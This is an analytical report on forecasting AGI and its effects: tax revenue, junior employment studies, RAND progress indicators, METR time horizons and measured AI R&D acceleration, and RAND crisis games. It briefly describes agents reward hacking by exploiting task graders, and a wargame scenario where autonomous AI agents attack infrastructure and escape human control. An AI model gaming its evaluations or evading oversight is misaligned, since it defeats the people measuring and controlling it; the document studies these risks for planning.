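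Within the rapid scenario, the middle 80 percent of forecasts run from 45.5 to 61.0 percent, a 15.5-point range that is nearly four times the gap between the slow and rapid medians. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* likewise notes that economists who agree on the chance of rapid progress can disagree completely about its effects on growth. To settle a budget, ministries therefore need to know how quickly firms adopt AI and whether displaced workers find new jobs, as well as having better forecasts of AI.

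### A larger economy with a smaller tax share

A government's tax revenue could grow more slowly than the economy if AI shifts income from labour to capital. In an example with invented numbers, the government taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. AI raises output by 20 percent, but labour's share of income falls from 60 to 40 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
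| Output | 100 | 120 |
| Labour income | 60 | 48 |
| Capital income | 40 | 72 |
| Tax on labour | 18 | 14.4 |
| Tax on capital | 6 | 10.8 |
| Total revenue | 24 | 25.2 |
| Revenue as a share of output | 24% | 21% |

The government collects more than before, but if its spending also grows by a fifth, to 28.8, it falls 3.6 short. Raising the tax on capital from 15 to 20 percent would close the gap.

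Workers' income after tax falls from 42 to 33.6. With a capital tax of about 27 percent, the government could pay workers the 8.4 they lost and have 25.2 left for everything else. Owners of capital would still have 52.8 after tax, up from 34. This supports Korinek's argument that institutions could compensate workers out of the gains from AGI.

It works only if the government can tax the gains. Suppose half of the capital income goes to foreign companies that the government cannot tax, as might happen in a country that buys its AI from abroad. At the old tax rates, revenue falls to 19.8, less than before AI arrived.

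### What to build before jobs disappear

In a business-as-usual scenario, a government mainly has to help people change jobs. If AGI is 20 years away, the government has time to shift taxes gradually from labour to capital. If AGI is five years away, the government would have to replace lost wages within a few years, possibly before agreeing on how to pay for this.

Korinek recommends testing the tax system and the safety net against all three scenarios. He also suggests introducing a small basic income that governments can increase when necessary. A small payment is fairly robust because it costs little if AGI never comes, and setting it up gives the government the legal authority, the list of recipients and the means to pay them. The citizens' dividend in *AI 2040: Plan A* would need all three as well.

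Before governments rely on taxes on capital and profits, they also need to work out who owns the capital and where companies report the profits. They can decide tax rates and the size of the payment later, provided they have agreed on a trigger for reviewing them.

A firm that stops training junior staff saves money if AI soon does the senior jobs too, but under business as usual it will run short of experienced people. Firms that can't tell which scenario they are in could keep hiring junior staff, but fewer of them, and teach them skills that are useful in more than one job.

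Economists need to measure employment and wages before any large displacement, because they can't reconstruct good data on hiring afterwards. Korinek wants governments to appoint teams that regularly update the probabilities of the scenarios, using AI test results, investment, adoption and economic statistics. Wages rise at first in all three of his scenarios, so they are a poor early sign, and healthy pay growth is not evidence against AGI.

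Productivity has a similar weakness. In the wage table, output rises by about 30 percent while the wage falls by almost two thirds, so a ministry that watched only output per worker would see the gain and miss the fall in wages. Labour's share of income distinguishes these outcomes better, but it can also fall for other reasons, such as weaker competition between firms.

### The Stanford study of young workers

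The most closely watched evidence of displacement comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), based on records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help automate, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026.

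Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The headline figure is the ratio between them:

**0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81, or 19 percent below**

About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and total employment among young people fell by only 2 percent, so the figure does not mean that 19 percent of their jobs disappeared. Workers over 25 showed no comparable gap. Employment across the whole sample grew by 6 percent, so there is no sign yet of widespread displacement.

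Some details do suggest AI is involved. The gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. Young people lost ground mainly in occupations where users have Claude do tasks outright, rather than in those where they use it mostly as an aid. Firms hired fewer young people but didn't dismiss more of them. A ministry that waits for layoffs could therefore miss this kind of displacement.

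Part of the gap between the most and least exposed occupations may have causes other than AI. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, but controlling for these hardly changes the estimate. The gap does shrink, from 18 to 9 percentage points, when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university.

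Employment in exposed jobs also boomed during the pandemic. Of the roughly 30-point relative decline since mid-2020, about 13 points only reverse that boom, and the other 17 leave young workers below their earlier position.

The most serious doubt is whether the result holds outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in a large national survey, where the margin of error included zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured an effect caused by AI.

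### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (*The Broken Ladder*, 2026) think remote work explains much more of the decline in junior hiring than AI does. New employees learn more slowly when they rarely meet colleagues, and managers find them harder to supervise, so firms that work remotely have a reason to prefer experienced people. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with. Rankings of occupations by these two traits have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

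Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, considered separately, each predict a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they include both, the remote-work effect remains, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also hired relatively fewer juniors later.

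The timing helps their case. Harvard economist David Deming points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. A New York Fed analysis that OPB describes linked rising unemployment among young graduates to remote work but not to AI.

However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP records and found that AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. They also found a gap among jobs that people can't do from home. The two teams use different data, and one defines "junior" by age while the other uses role and work history. Lambert and Schindler, whose data end in 2025, do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

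Both causes may contribute. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning), Deming argues that remote work turned routine office tasks into a form machines can read. One useful test would be to follow firms that bring staff back to the office. If they start hiring juniors again for AI-exposed jobs, remote work becomes the better explanation.

If remote work caused the gap, better supervision and more time in the office could fix it, but they would do little for people whose tasks AI has taken over. Even proof that AI caused the whole gap would not show that AGI was near, because Korinek's business-as-usual scenario also includes some displacement. If the gap spread to experienced workers and no new jobs replaced the old ones, that would be stronger evidence for his other two scenarios.

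Unemployment among recent graduates is a weaker sign than the hiring data. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that graduates' position had been worsening for years before firms adopted generative AI. EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. That conclusion is a little too strong, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI even in occupations with few graduates.

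### What the official figures can hide

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026) reports that the government also lowered its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. Revisions of that size make a single month's figure almost useless for choosing between scenarios, so the November drop is not evidence of AI displacement.

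The unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, from 4.5 percent a year earlier, but the labour force also shrank by about 1.04 million, and the rate leaves out people who are not looking for work. If all of those people had stayed in the labour force and failed to find jobs, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent. Economists cite retirements and tighter immigration as likely reasons the labour force shrank, so participation can fall sharply for reasons unrelated to AI.

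A smaller labour force also needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Some economists think almost no job growth would now be enough, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). A payroll figure near zero would have been alarming in 2023, when employers were adding about 166,000 jobs a month.

The AI boom is also creating jobs. Spending on data centre construction nearly doubled in a year, to an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October. Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and factories added 101,000, partly because of this building work. These jobs could hide office job losses while the boom lasts. If investors then stopped paying for data centres because AI had disappointed, construction workers would lose their jobs, and the payroll figures alone could make it look as though AI had replaced them.

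Average hourly pay rose by 3 percent in the year to November, before inflation. If firms hire fewer low-paid juniors, the average can rise without anyone getting a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by tracking people who stayed at the same firm separately from people who had just joined one. Base pay differed little with AI exposure in either group, but their records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in the most exposed jobs.

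## RAND's indicators of AI progress and what they show now

Employment figures change only after firms have changed how they hire. In their 2026 report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues collect indicators that should change earlier, and link each one to a question forecasters disagree about. They don't forecast a date for AGI, which they define by the economically valuable work it can do.

The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of the report from the lead researcher's outlines, and the human team checked and revised it many times. The team found wrong dates, misattributed quotations, citations of papers that do not exist, and claims more confident than their sources. Every co-author then reviewed every reference before publication. The team saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, but models trained on similar text may share blind spots. The report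 contains no original experiments, so readers can check any figure they rely on against its source.

### Three stages and three disputes

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one when they talk about the arrival of AGI. First, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then firms build it into products and daily work. Later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

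The event a government should watch for depends on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists, so security measures should begin when a model demonstrates such a capability. Retraining and unemployment insurance can wait for observed job losses, but only if the government has passed the laws and secured the funding years earlier.

Forecasters disagree first about whether today's methods can reach AGI if developers keep adding computing power and data. Optimists point out that performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun think language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan. Text is also finite, and by one estimate developers will use up high-quality public writing between 2026 and 2032. Because both camps expect test scores to keep rising, Sarma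 and colleagues would instead watch whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can solve problems unlike anything in their training data.

Diffusion is the issue that divides Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI 2027 team. Current adoption figures may never settle their dispute, because an AI that could solve its own deployment problems might spread quite differently from a chatbot.

Researchers disagree about takeoff, meaning what happens once AI can do much of AI research. Some expect steady improvement that outsiders can watch, while others expect a feedback loop inside a laboratory, like the one in *AI 2027*. A third group thinks scarce hardware, data or ideas would still hold progress back. The most direct evidence is the share of AI research that AI does. But a rising share doesn't prove progress is speeding up, because companies may need more automation just to maintain the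 same pace.

Sarma and colleagues sort experts by how they answer these questions.

| Position | Main assumption | Timing | Advice to planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Today's methods are enough, and AI speeds up AI research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest in safety urgently |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Scaling needs some new methods | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2040s | Build capacity steadily |
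| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning hits fundamental limits | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI and avoid over-preparing |
| Economic sceptic | Technology may advance fast, but deployment is slow | Economic change in the 2040s or later | Respond to job losses as they appear |

The positions overlap, since someone can expect AGI by 2030 and still be an economic sceptic. None of them covers a long stagnation. Sarma and colleagues consider another "AI winter" plausible but do not develop it as a scenario, so a department that uses their framework has to add that scenario itself.

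### How far to trust the signals

Sarma and colleagues rate six commonly cited signals by how consistent and independent they are, not by how well they predict AGI. They give the highest rating to growth in computing power, capital investment and the shift in forecasts towards earlier dates. Scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's performance and the resources used to train it, get a medium rating. They give the lowest rating to exact dates for AGI and forecasts of its economic effects.

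Forecasts have moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task went from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour went from 2164 to 2116. On Metaculus, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Experts' tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever someone asks can't explain the change, because it would push the dates later each year.

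The high rating is still generous, because forecasters read the same news and often each other's work, so their errors can be correlated, as Sarma and colleagues warn. The averages also hide wide disagreement. A 2025 survey asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81 percent chance and another quarter gave it 30 percent.

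Investment is also an imperfect indicator of AI progress. Large technology firms planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and have spent more since. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom, received about $500 million over a decade. But the firms that spend the most also make some of the boldest claims, and a firm may invest mainly because it fears what would happen if a rival succeeded first.

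Revenue can also mislead because the total for several companies can accelerate when a faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it, even if no company's own growth speeds up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic had become a larger part of the total.

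For continuing use, Sarma and colleagues propose five indicators.

| Indicator | Reading in early 2026 | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on unfamiliar problems | Expert level on some tests, well below it on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Whether today's methods are enough |
| Automation of AI research | AI helps with programming and research, while people set the strategy and form new hypotheses | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
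| Economic use | Some workers are more productive, but national statistics show no effect | How fast AI changes the economy |
| Investment in computing | The largest training runs cost $100 million to $1 billion | Whether scaling still pays |
| Security-sensitive skills | Broad knowledge, but little ability to carry out complex operations alone | When knowledge becomes a practical threat |

Several of these readings are out of date, and the one for ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles meant to resist memorisation, was already out of date when RAND published it. Elsewhere in the same report, Sarma and colleagues give scores for 20 February of about 85 percent for a Google model and 70 percent for an Anthropic model, which are hard to reconcile with "well below" expert level. The reading for FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, no longer holds either. The last row predates several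 AI-driven hacking incidents in 2026 noted by The Indian Express.

### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, but it is easy to misread. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates it. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the average time of those who succeed as each task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent.

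If h is that length and t is the length of some other task, a curve of this kind has the form

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)**

where b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For an 80 percent chance, (t ÷ h)ᵇ has to equal 0.25. If b is 1, the task can then be only a quarter as long, so a model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of 10. A manager deciding how much work to hand over without checking it needs the 80 percent figure, or a stricter one. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

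Time horizons are measured in hours of human work. An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, and a long horizon doesn't mean that it can run unattended for that long. METR's professionals start without knowing the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's. Nearly all the tasks can be scored automatically, unlike most real work, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

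By 2026 METR was running out of hard tasks. Without enough tasks that a model often fails, METR can't place the curve precisely, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate a lot. Even for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. In May 2026 METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

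On 20 November, METR published new measurements that add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months.

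The models did much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR to use, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers train models for coding and mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can check. They can't check a choice of research direction that way, or at least not for months. The most important open question about the trend is now how far the gains in checkable work will carry over to other work.

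### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which could make its recent rise look steeper than it was, or because its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models.

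METR has further doubts, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and an index of easily checked tasks may overstate real improvement. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The finding also shows a gap in RAND's list of reliable signals. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, so anyone tracking only compute would have missed it. The acceleration also looks smaller in public models alone. Anthropic's own estimate, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

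Anthropic had been more cautious in its public risk report in August, which described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

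The best evidence against a rapid takeoff comes from OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. The writer Ramez Naam examined this data, along with similar data from Google, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 percent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam thinks tests favour tidy problems because a program has to be able to mark them, and that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

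His data can understate progress, because staff may give models harder jobs as the models improve, and the success rate can then stay flat. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but its tasks are unlike most real work.

The two findings also come from different companies. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less detail than OpenAI, and METR has not published a comparable study of OpenAI. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on tests while OpenAI's staff see modest gains in daily research. METR's results on judgement tasks support Naam here, and so does the fact that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant and direct the research themselves. So far, there is good evidence that AI speeds up well-specified work at one company, but weak evidence that it can replace the people who decide what to work on. By March 2028,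 OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can make some of those decisions.

### Two triggers and the case against tripwires

Sarma and colleagues say planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress if, for example, AI independently completes software projects lasting several weeks or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The first trigger may be close. If a 50 percent horizon of one working week doubles in 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around March 2027. But the trigger doesn't specify a success rate or say whether the project must be real. At 80 percent success, or on the messy work in Naam's data, the trigger could be years away.

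The second depends even more on its wording. By METR's estimates, AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The same progress then takes

**1 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 59 percent**

of the time it used to, so with the same staff AI saves about 41 percent of their working time. If that counts as automation, Anthropic is most of the way to the trigger. If only work that AI does without a person counts, it is probably far away.

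Sarma and colleagues want planners to set explicit triggers for reviewing a plan, but they oppose tripwires that set off a fixed response. They note that AI has passed professional exams and made tests obsolete that were meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what they mean once they appear to have been met, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee.

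The point about past milestones is weak. Governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed the bar exam, so their inaction is little evidence of what they would have done if they had promised. The case for committing in advance is that the people who decide whether a threshold has been crossed often lose money or power if it has, which gives them a strong reason to find fault with the measurement. If they have already promised in public to act, others can hold them to it.

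The dispute about Anthropic's factor of 2 is a good test of both arguments. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further after METR's November report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her view that Anthropic had probably passed the threshold it calls "dramatic acceleration".

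The dispute confirms that people contest thresholds in real time. However, METR could challenge Anthropic only because the company had committed to something specific enough to check. If the August report had only called the acceleration "significant", nobody could have argued that it was wrong.

A better commitment would settle in advance how to treat uncertainty. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3. A company that acts only when the whole range is above 2 would not have acted yet, while one that acts when any part of it is above 2 would have. A government could use the second rule for small, reversible steps, such as an urgent review, and the first for larger ones. It would also be better for someone other than the company to take the measurement. This approach keeps the flexibility Sarma and colleagues want, because the review can still lead to several responses.

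### How indicators fail

An indicator can be accurate and still give planners little help with the question they care about. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human players in 1997. That trend could not show when AI would write software. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the chess prediction with the poor record of forecasts about machine intelligence in general, which has no agreed scale.

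Tests also become less useful once leading models all score near the top. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86 percent in 2023, close to the roughly 90 percent scored by human experts. Other leading models then reached the high 80s too, and their scores were too close to rank them. In a two-year experiment that Sarma and colleagues describe, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on such tests, the superforecasters by more.

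A model may also score highly because it has seen the questions. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU questions, GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57 percent of the time, which would be hard to do by reasoning alone. Developers can also tune a model for a particular test. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard, for example, differed substantially from the one people could download. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results.

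Agents can also cheat by exploiting a flaw in the way a program marks the task to get full marks without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with software and by hand, and several people review each suspicious run before METR corrects the score. Each model has about a thousand runs, so an evaluation typically takes at least one or two weeks. Companies release models quickly, and METR has skipped some notable ones for lack of staff.

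Asking people how much AI helps them is faster but much less reliable. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. If staff were 12 times as productive and nothing else held them back, progress would be many times faster, not about twice as fast. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample and the way the company framed the questions.

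Experiments avoid some of these errors but are becoming harder to run. METR used to time developers with and without AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, many of them now run several AI agents at once on different tasks, so the time spent on any one task is no longer very informative.

The best evidence is often secret. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions in the November report make METR's work harder to check. He argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This reasonable concern will apply to every good measure of AI research automation, because whatever explains a speed-up also helps rivals copy it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies record the same figures,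 such as the share of experiments that AI agents run, in a standard format and give them to regulators or trusted evaluators without publishing them. Companies could start recording these figures before anyone agrees on sharing them, so that the records exist when a government needs them.

### Choosing questions that would change a forecast

Planners have to choose which of the many imperfect measures to spend time on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 32 experts to help set priorities for research on forecasting AI, and 15 took part. The topics they rated highest included the quality of the measures and how to make forecasts useful for decisions.

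The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called conditional trees for this purpose. Forecasters start with a question that nobody can resolve soon. Experts suggest nearer events that would change their minds about it, and turn each into a question with a clear deadline. They then estimate the chance of each event, and what their forecast for the original question would be if the event happened and if it did not. The events form the branches of a tree, and forecasters can add further questions to each branch. The most useful question is the one whose answer should change the original forecast most.

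A simple way to compare questions is to calculate the average movement:

**average movement = chance of yes × change if yes + chance of no × change if no**

Both changes count as positive numbers. In an example with invented numbers, a ministry estimates a 30 percent chance that AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 and considers three questions for the coming year.

| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Average movement |
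|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will outside researchers find a similar speed-up at a second company? | 40% | 50% | 17% | 16 points |
| Will a company announce that people no longer work on its next model? | 1% | 95% | 29.3% | 1.3 points |
| Will any model set a new record on the Epoch index? | 98% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 1 point |

The announcement would be by far the most dramatic news, but it is so unlikely that the ministry would learn almost nothing by waiting for it. The ministry would learn even less by waiting for the record, because the record is so likely. Evidence from a second company could go either way, and the ministry would learn something from either result.

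The two later forecasts, weighted by the chance of each answer, must also average out to the present one. Here, 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 17 is about 30, so the forecasts are consistent. Experts who say that a "yes" would raise their forecast but a "no" would not lower it have made a mistake. Like the calculations with Bayes' rule, the result depends on the judgement of experts, who can leave out the event that turns out to matter.

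Even a large shift matters only if it could change a decision. The second company's data could settle whether to take a measure that makes sense only above 40 percent, but not whether to buy a safeguard that is worthwhile at anything above 5 percent.

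## Crisis games and a test of government capabilities

A government that has agreed on a trigger also needs to be able to act on it. It may lack the legal power to shut down an AI system, the experts to examine one, or a plan for who takes charge. RAND looks for such gaps by putting officials and experts through invented crises and recording what they find missing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, also look for gaps, by rating the things a government might need to do against a large set of scenarios.

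### Two hours as the President's advisers

RAND's games follow its "Day After" format, which it first used to study the spread of nuclear weapons. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a version from 1995, in which senior people from government and industry worked through a conflict between Iran and the United States. RAND ran it six times in five months and refined it each time. The AI games run on a platform named Infinite Potential. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had run 52 games using nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a game, that is about 13 players each:

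**1,400 ÷ (52 × 2) ≈ 13**

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The games do not try to predict when AGI will arrive. In an interview with RAND, its vice-president Jim Mitre says he doesn't know how AI will develop over the next five years, but thinks the consequences of AGI would be so large that the US government should prepare anyway. The game designers expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for Congress or the White House to deal with them all in advance.

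*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which 10 to 16 people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. RAND chooses them for their careers and knowledge, and they need no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

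An expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss what the crisis means for national security, consider the courses of action their staff have prepared, and agree on advice for the President. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. At the end, they review their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or make it less severe.

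A notetaker records the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they wished someone had written. The notetaker also records needs that players imply but do not state, so the findings depend partly on how staff interpret the conversation. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several games and write an after-action report.

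### The Robot Insurgency scenario

Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack across the United States on targets including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible.

In all four games, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected of the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces to stop China from acting elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI system acting on its own, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the system spread. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same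 time, so the players asked above all for a faster way to trace the attack.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Every group wanted to shut down machines that might be infected. But the players did not know which machines were most at risk, where they were, or whether the government could switch them off without cutting off services that people need to survive.

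A week later in the story, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. RAND's researchers call this a loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

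All four groups now wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks, so the government might be unable to coordinate anything. Players in two games disagreed about what to tell the public. Some thought civilians should destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the country's recovery.

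Many players concluded that an effective response might be nearly impossible by this stage, so most of the measures they asked for have to be in place before the attack. Among the cheapest was a private channel to the Chinese government for discussing rogue AI, which would be useful in either turn. If the agents are loose, the two governments need to coordinate, and if Washington wrongly suspects China, Beijing could use the channel to deny responsibility before the United States mobilises.

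### Four reports and some games counted twice

RAND has since combined games from several scenarios in larger reports.

| Subject | Games | Period | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society; Cyber Surprise; European Energy; Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula; Remote Control |
| Economic and social disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society |
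| Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or using European scenarios |
| Foreign exploitation of unrest | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |

The numbers of games can't be added to get a total, because some games probably appear in more than one report. Business and Civil Society is in both of the first two reports, whose periods overlap by nine months. The European Energy games in the loss-of-control report may also be among the 17 European ones. A finding that appears in two reports may therefore come from the same game.

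RAND's report on these 26 games treats loss of control broadly, as a period in which social legitimacy and economic stability might collapse along with technical control. That is why it includes a scenario about business and civil society. The Robot Insurgency games are not among its five scenarios.

**Economic and social disruption.** RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* describes how players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment insurance could respond. They expected income tax receipts to fall just as demand for public spending rose. RAND recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and having lawmakers authorise emergency payments in advance, to start when displacement crosses a threshold. It also suggests trying out shorter working weeks, a basic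 income and national service before a crisis. The threshold for emergency payments should not depend on a single month's payroll figure, because later revisions might overturn it.

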